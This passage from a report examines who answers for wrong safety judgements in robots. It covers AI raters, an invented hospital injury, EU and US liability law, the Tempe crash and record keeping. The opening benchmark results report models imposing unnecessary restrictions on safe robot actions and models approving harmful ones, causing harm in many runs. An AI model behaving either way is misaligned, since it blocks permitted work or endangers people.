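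The models were more accurate when they also had predicted images of the outcome, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples. GPT-6-Astra's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.0% with these additions.

Other benchmarks show the same range. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose an unnecessary restriction for 83% of the single images in which the robot could safely go ahead. MiMo-Embodied-7B did so for only 1.5%, but told the robot to go ahead in 66% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question or a precaution. Even when AI models only had to check answers against a reference, their kappa with the human consensus was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.98 between two people. In text safety, Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of AI models labelling the same chatbot replies disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

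AI models may still be more useful as separate raters than as judges of their own actions. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether hazardous household instructions were risky, and it answered yes for 89% of them. When it controlled a robot under the same instructions, it caused harm in 39% of runs. A separate risk judgement before each task might have prevented much of that harm. But the researchers asked the risk question only about hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

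Labels from what actually happened worked better for predicting physical events than any AI model's opinion. The small network in *WAtcher* learned from actions that a simulator had carried out and checked for collisions and falls. Its balanced accuracy was about 94% on the 300 actions but fell to 77% on a sample from four tasks it had not seen in training, only slightly above the 74% that GPT-6-Astra achieved with the extra information. A robot that takes on new tasks will therefore keep needing new labels, and people will have to decide again which contacts count as harm.

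## Who answers for a wrong safety judgement in a deployed robot

Months after a rater has moved on to other work, a robot may act on one of their safety labels in a building the rater has never heard of, and somebody may get hurt.

In an invented case, a hospital uses a small robot to carry medicine between wards. The robot comes round a corner at 1.2 metres per second, with a 70-year-old visitor half a metre ahead. It brakes too late and knocks her down, breaking her hip. The robot's safety filter had scored the move just beforehand and allowed it.

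### One injury traced back

Eight months earlier, three raters at a labelling firm each judged the same 300 recordings of the robot passing close to people at corners. The firm had told them to mark a pass unsafe only if the robot touched someone. Two raters marked every pass safe, and the third marked every pass unsafe because a person might have stepped out. The safety function learned from all 900 labels and scored such passes 0.67. An engineer at the manufacturer had set the threshold at 0.5, so the filter allowed them.

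The recordings came from warehouses, where the robot never went faster than 0.8 metres per second. The hospital had raised the limit from 0.8 to 1.2, which the manual allowed, because deliveries were running late. Braking slows the robot by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 0.32 metres to stop from the lower speed and 0.72 metres from the higher one.

Any one of several people could have prevented the injury. At the old speed, the robot would have stopped in time. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter would have blocked the pass. If the firm had told raters to count near misses, the score would probably have been far below 0.5. Each of these decisions helped cause the injury, so causation alone can't determine who should pay.

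Changing one label from "safe" to "unsafe" would have lowered the score by only 1/900, or about 0.001. To bring the score below 0.5, one of the two lenient raters would have had to change more than 150 labels, and her instructions gave her no reason to.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | A few seconds of video and the firm's instructions | Report that near misses looked dangerous |
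| Labelling firm | One rater in three objected to every pass | Ask the manufacturer whether near misses count |
| Engineer | The score was 0.67 and the threshold 0.5 | Find out why a third of the labels said "unsafe" |
| Manufacturer | The recordings stopped at 0.8 metres per second, but the manual allowed 1.2 | Test the higher speed or lock it |
| Hospital | Frail people use its corridors | Ask whether the higher speed was safe near them |

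Only the manufacturer could put these facts together. It could demand the labels from the firm and ask the hospital about its corridors. The hospital had no access to the labels, and the raters didn't know where the robot would work.

### What the visitor must prove in Europe

In the European Union, too, liability falls first on the manufacturer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, and it counts software as a product. The visitor must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

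The directive covers products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December in the original text. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive, so a hospital could have two identical robots under different rules.

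A product counts as defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people may reasonably expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so.

That last point matters for safety filters because every useful filter sometimes misses. The test is what people may expect, not what the developer promised. A developer might still argue that the injury fell within a stated miss rate of 5% and so shows no defect, though the visitor never agreed to that rate. Courts have yet to settle this because the directive is only now starting to apply.

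The visitor can't inspect the safety function herself, so the rules on evidence matter as much as the definition of a defect. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

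The third rater's objections could decide the case. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is hard to argue when there are 300 "unsafe" labels. However, the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so if the engineers had taken a majority vote and deleted the outvoted labels, it would have none of those labels to disclose.

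The hospital's decision to raise the speed would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the visitor, because the directive does not allow reductions for the acts of third parties. The manufacturer also could not limit its liability to her by contract, though it could try to recover part of the money from others afterwards.

The hospital would count as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the robot outside the manufacturer's control and then supplied it or put it into service. Choosing a speed that the manual allows would hardly be a substantial modification. Bypassing a speed lock might be, but the hospital could argue that it never put the robot into service, because the directive defines that as the first use of a product that is not already on the market.

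The directive also covers makers of defective components, including software, so a company that sold the manufacturer a finished safety filter could be liable too. Labels may not count as components, because they shape the filter but are not a working part of it, and the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The directive makes certain businesses liable, not employees who label recordings, though national negligence law may still apply to those employees and their firms.

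If the robot had only frightened the visitor, she could not claim under the directive unless the fright caused medically recognised psychological harm. Raters who label a robot's pass unsafe because it feels threatening are therefore often recording something that product law does not compensate.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If the visitor sues the hospital for raising the speed, she therefore depends on national rules of evidence.

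### Negligence and product claims in the United States

An American visitor could sue under state law in two main ways. For a negligence claim, she must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a person should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a review of the 300 disputed recordings would have cost $3,000 and removed a 5% chance of a $200,000 injury. The expected harm is $10,000, so the manufacturer should have paid for the review. The formula seldom reaches an individual rater, because more care over one recording would have changed the score by about 0.001 and prevented nothing. Courts use it as a guide and rarely work out the numbers.

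Her other option is a product liability claim against the manufacturer or seller. Many states treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A claimant would look for an alternative like the separate safety network in the maze experiment, which missed fewer dangers without blocking more safe actions.

American juries often divide the blame. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026) describes a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a Florida crash in which the car was on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The jury put about two thirds of the fault on the driver and one third on Tesla, and most of the award was punitive damages. Tesla has appealed. Under the EU directive, the driver's fault would not have reduced what a liable manufacturer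 owed the victims.

Claimants often sue the person at the controls along with the company. In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, reports that the family alleges a defective driver-assistance design was to blame.

No reported case appears to have held a data labeller liable for an injury caused by a machine trained on the labels. Injured people have little reason to sue a labeller, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work and have more money. A claimant would also have to prove that one labeller's labels, among many thousands, changed what the machine did.

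### The Tempe crash

In the best-known case about a human supervisor, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes but does not decide legal liability, found several failures. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but, according to investigators quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

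NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber made its software wait one second between recognising a hazard and braking, because the company worried that false alarms would cause needless emergency manoeuvres. This delay worked much like a lenient threshold. The software recognised the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, leaving 0.2 seconds after the wait. Uber had also not designed the braking system to avoid a collision that was already imminent, as KPBS (2019) reported, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

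The NTSB told the US Senate that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted throughout the trip. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also lists Uber's failings as contributing causes. Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators badly, and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works well. It could check recordings of its operators but rarely did, and it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

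Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Her lawyers argued that she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used for work (Fox News, 2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family. A county prosecutor had announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company.

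### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame an accident on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

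The Tempe case fits in one respect, because prosecutors charged only the person in the car. Nobody faced criminal charges over the one-second wait or the smaller crew.

But an operator who can stop a machine also has duties. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg when the sensors detected her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop at that speed. Vasquez may not have been able to see as far in the dark as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

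Vasquez's control over the car depended on whether Uber expected her to watch the road or wait for the software's alarm. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, but the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car had about 4 metres left to travel and no one could have reacted in time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly then. Vasquez had a real duty, but Uber also had a duty to make sure that its operators could carry out theirs hour after hour.

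Labellers fit only half of Elish's description. They have little control over the machine, but they are not present at the accident. No camera films them when it happens and police don't interview them, so the public is unlikely to blame them.

A company can still blame the raters internally. After the hospital injury, the manufacturer might report a "labelling error", replace the two lenient raters and buy new labels under the same instructions, so the next safety function would allow the same pass.

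Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers who had reviewed driving videos and passed problems on to engineers. In the report that Carrier Management republished, five employees said they regularly saw the cars speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. One described a car going 60 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. Labellers saw only the recordings managers assigned them, so they might never have seen the worst failures. These are the former employees' accounts. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. If the accounts are right, the labellers knew about a danger but only had the authority to report it.

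The argument about duties applies to labellers too. A rater who marks 300 recordings safe without playing them has neglected something within her control, however long ago she did it, but a rater who watched them all and followed the firm's instructions has not. Raters should also report their doubts, but only if the firm gives them a way to do so and someone is obliged to reply.

### Two suits by people who say they gave warnings

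Safety staff say in two recent lawsuits that their employers punished them for objecting. Neither lawsuit is about a wrong label, and no court has found the allegations true.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He says he warned them that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* describes further allegations that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company showed potential investors a detailed safety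 plan and weakened it after a major funding round.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will discredit his claims in court. By early December 2026, no claim had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

The other suit concerns the people who supervise test cars. Javier Medrano managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston, where safety operators rode in self-driving cars. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* reports that these operators let the cars get into dangerous situations and intervened at the last moment to produce training data. Their interventions would then also teach the cars what is unsafe, and an operator who intervened late because they were tired could add a misleading label to the data as well as cause a crash.

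Medrano alleges that the fleet grew from 15 operators to 38, working around the clock in three shifts, while he remained the only manager. He says Tesla's standard was one manager for every 15 operators, which would have meant three managers. At 2:05 a.m. one day in March 2025, another vehicle sideswiped a test car, and he says he was so exhausted that he answered the operator's call while asleep and gave bad advice. He says that when he complained, the personnel department told him to put his phone on "Do Not Disturb".

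Tesla fired him on 1 May 2025. He is suing for unlawful retaliation and wants his job back as well as damages. The suit became public in July 2026. In a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026), he denies negligence and calls the botched response a "direct, predictable symptom" of Tesla's defective safety protocols and understaffing. His argument is close to Elish's, with himself as the person in the crumple zone. Tesla had not commented publicly when The Next Web reported the suit. BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* gives 19 November 2026 as the date for a pretrial conference, but no outcome appears to have been reported.

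Both suits show why a company should record objections when people make them. If Gruendel's and Medrano's warnings exist in dated messages, a court can compare them with what the executives did next instead of having to choose between conflicting memories.

### Who has the authority to intervene

Responsibility is easier to assign if a company decides before an accident who may stop the robot. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use *intervention authority* to mean who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. They argue that any claim that a robot is safe must make this clear, because a filter may change the robot's actions and a supervisor may take control.

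Formal authority to intervene only helps if the intervention is physically possible. Gao and colleagues write that a human takeover needs a time limit on the handover. If the handover could take longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. Stopping isn't always safe, since a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

In the hospital, a nurse with a stop button would have had authority over the robot but only about 0.4 seconds to press it (half a metre at 1.2 metres per second). The filter had the authority to block the move and could have done so in time, but its threshold allowed the pass. The raters had no authority over the robot. Holding the nurse or the raters responsible for failing to stop it would therefore make little sense.

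The number of supervisors can also affect when a robot asks for help. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot calls a person when a situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. The thresholds for calling depend partly on how much supervision is available. In a test, ten people each supervised simulated robots while playing a memory game, and the method improved both the robots' work and the people's scores. But if a company using this method cut its supervision budget, its robots would ask for help less often. Whoever sets the staffing level therefore helps set the threshold, possibly without knowing it.

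The survey's definition covers single actions, but the most important decisions in the hospital case were about settings. A company would also need to say who may change the threshold, the speed limit and the instructions to raters, and who can refuse a change.

### Records that would make a judgement traceable

An investigator could work out how the hospital injury happened only if the companies had kept the right records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, which covers part of what an investigator would need.

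| Record | What it would show in the hospital case | Does the AI Act's documentation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave each label, and when | The same two raters marked every pass safe | Not specifically |
| The instructions to raters | Near misses did not count as unsafe | Yes, as part of the labelling procedure |
| Dissenting labels | One rater in three objected to every pass | Not specifically |
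| The threshold and the tests behind it | Nobody tested the filter above 0.8 metres per second | Yes, as part of the testing records |
| Who approved the threshold | Who accepted the disputed passes | Partly, since responsible people must sign the test reports |
| Later changes | The hospital raised the speed limit | The developer's changes only |

A developer can therefore comply without keeping the two records that would best show whether a wrong label came from a careless rater or a bad instruction. No company appears to have published a policy that requires all six records for its robots' safety labels. Tesla's labellers passed problems on to engineers, but the Reuters account mentions no lasting record of their objections or the engineers' replies.

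Engineers already have reasons to keep some of this information. Gao and colleagues want a robot's training records and software to be traceable across versions, so that engineers can tell which version produced which behaviour. They also say that assessing a robot's performance requires validated sources of labels and a record of any human help. The same system could link each version of a safety function to its labels, instructions and threshold.

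Companies would have to keep the records for as long as an injured person can bring a claim. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on a learning machine's safety decisions for one year. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, and can generally claim for up to ten years after the product's sale. A manufacturer that deleted the data after a year could comply with the Machinery Regulation but be unable to show the data to a court in a later liability case. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years, which is much closer to the time limit for claims.

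Accident records also depend on how long after the software switches off a crash still counts. The Reuters investigation found that Tesla's safety statistics include a crash only if its self-driving software was on or had switched off within the previous five seconds. The US government requires carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. If the software hands control to the driver ten seconds before impact, the crash is missing from Tesla's statistics, and anyone who relied on them would attribute it to the driver.

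Detailed records could also make raters easier to blame, because a named person who marked a pass safe is an obvious target. A company can reduce that risk by identifying raters with codes and storing their names separately, for use only when someone needs to check whether a rater did the work. With the labels, it should record the names of the people who wrote the instructions and approved the threshold, since they had more control over what the robot did than the raters did.
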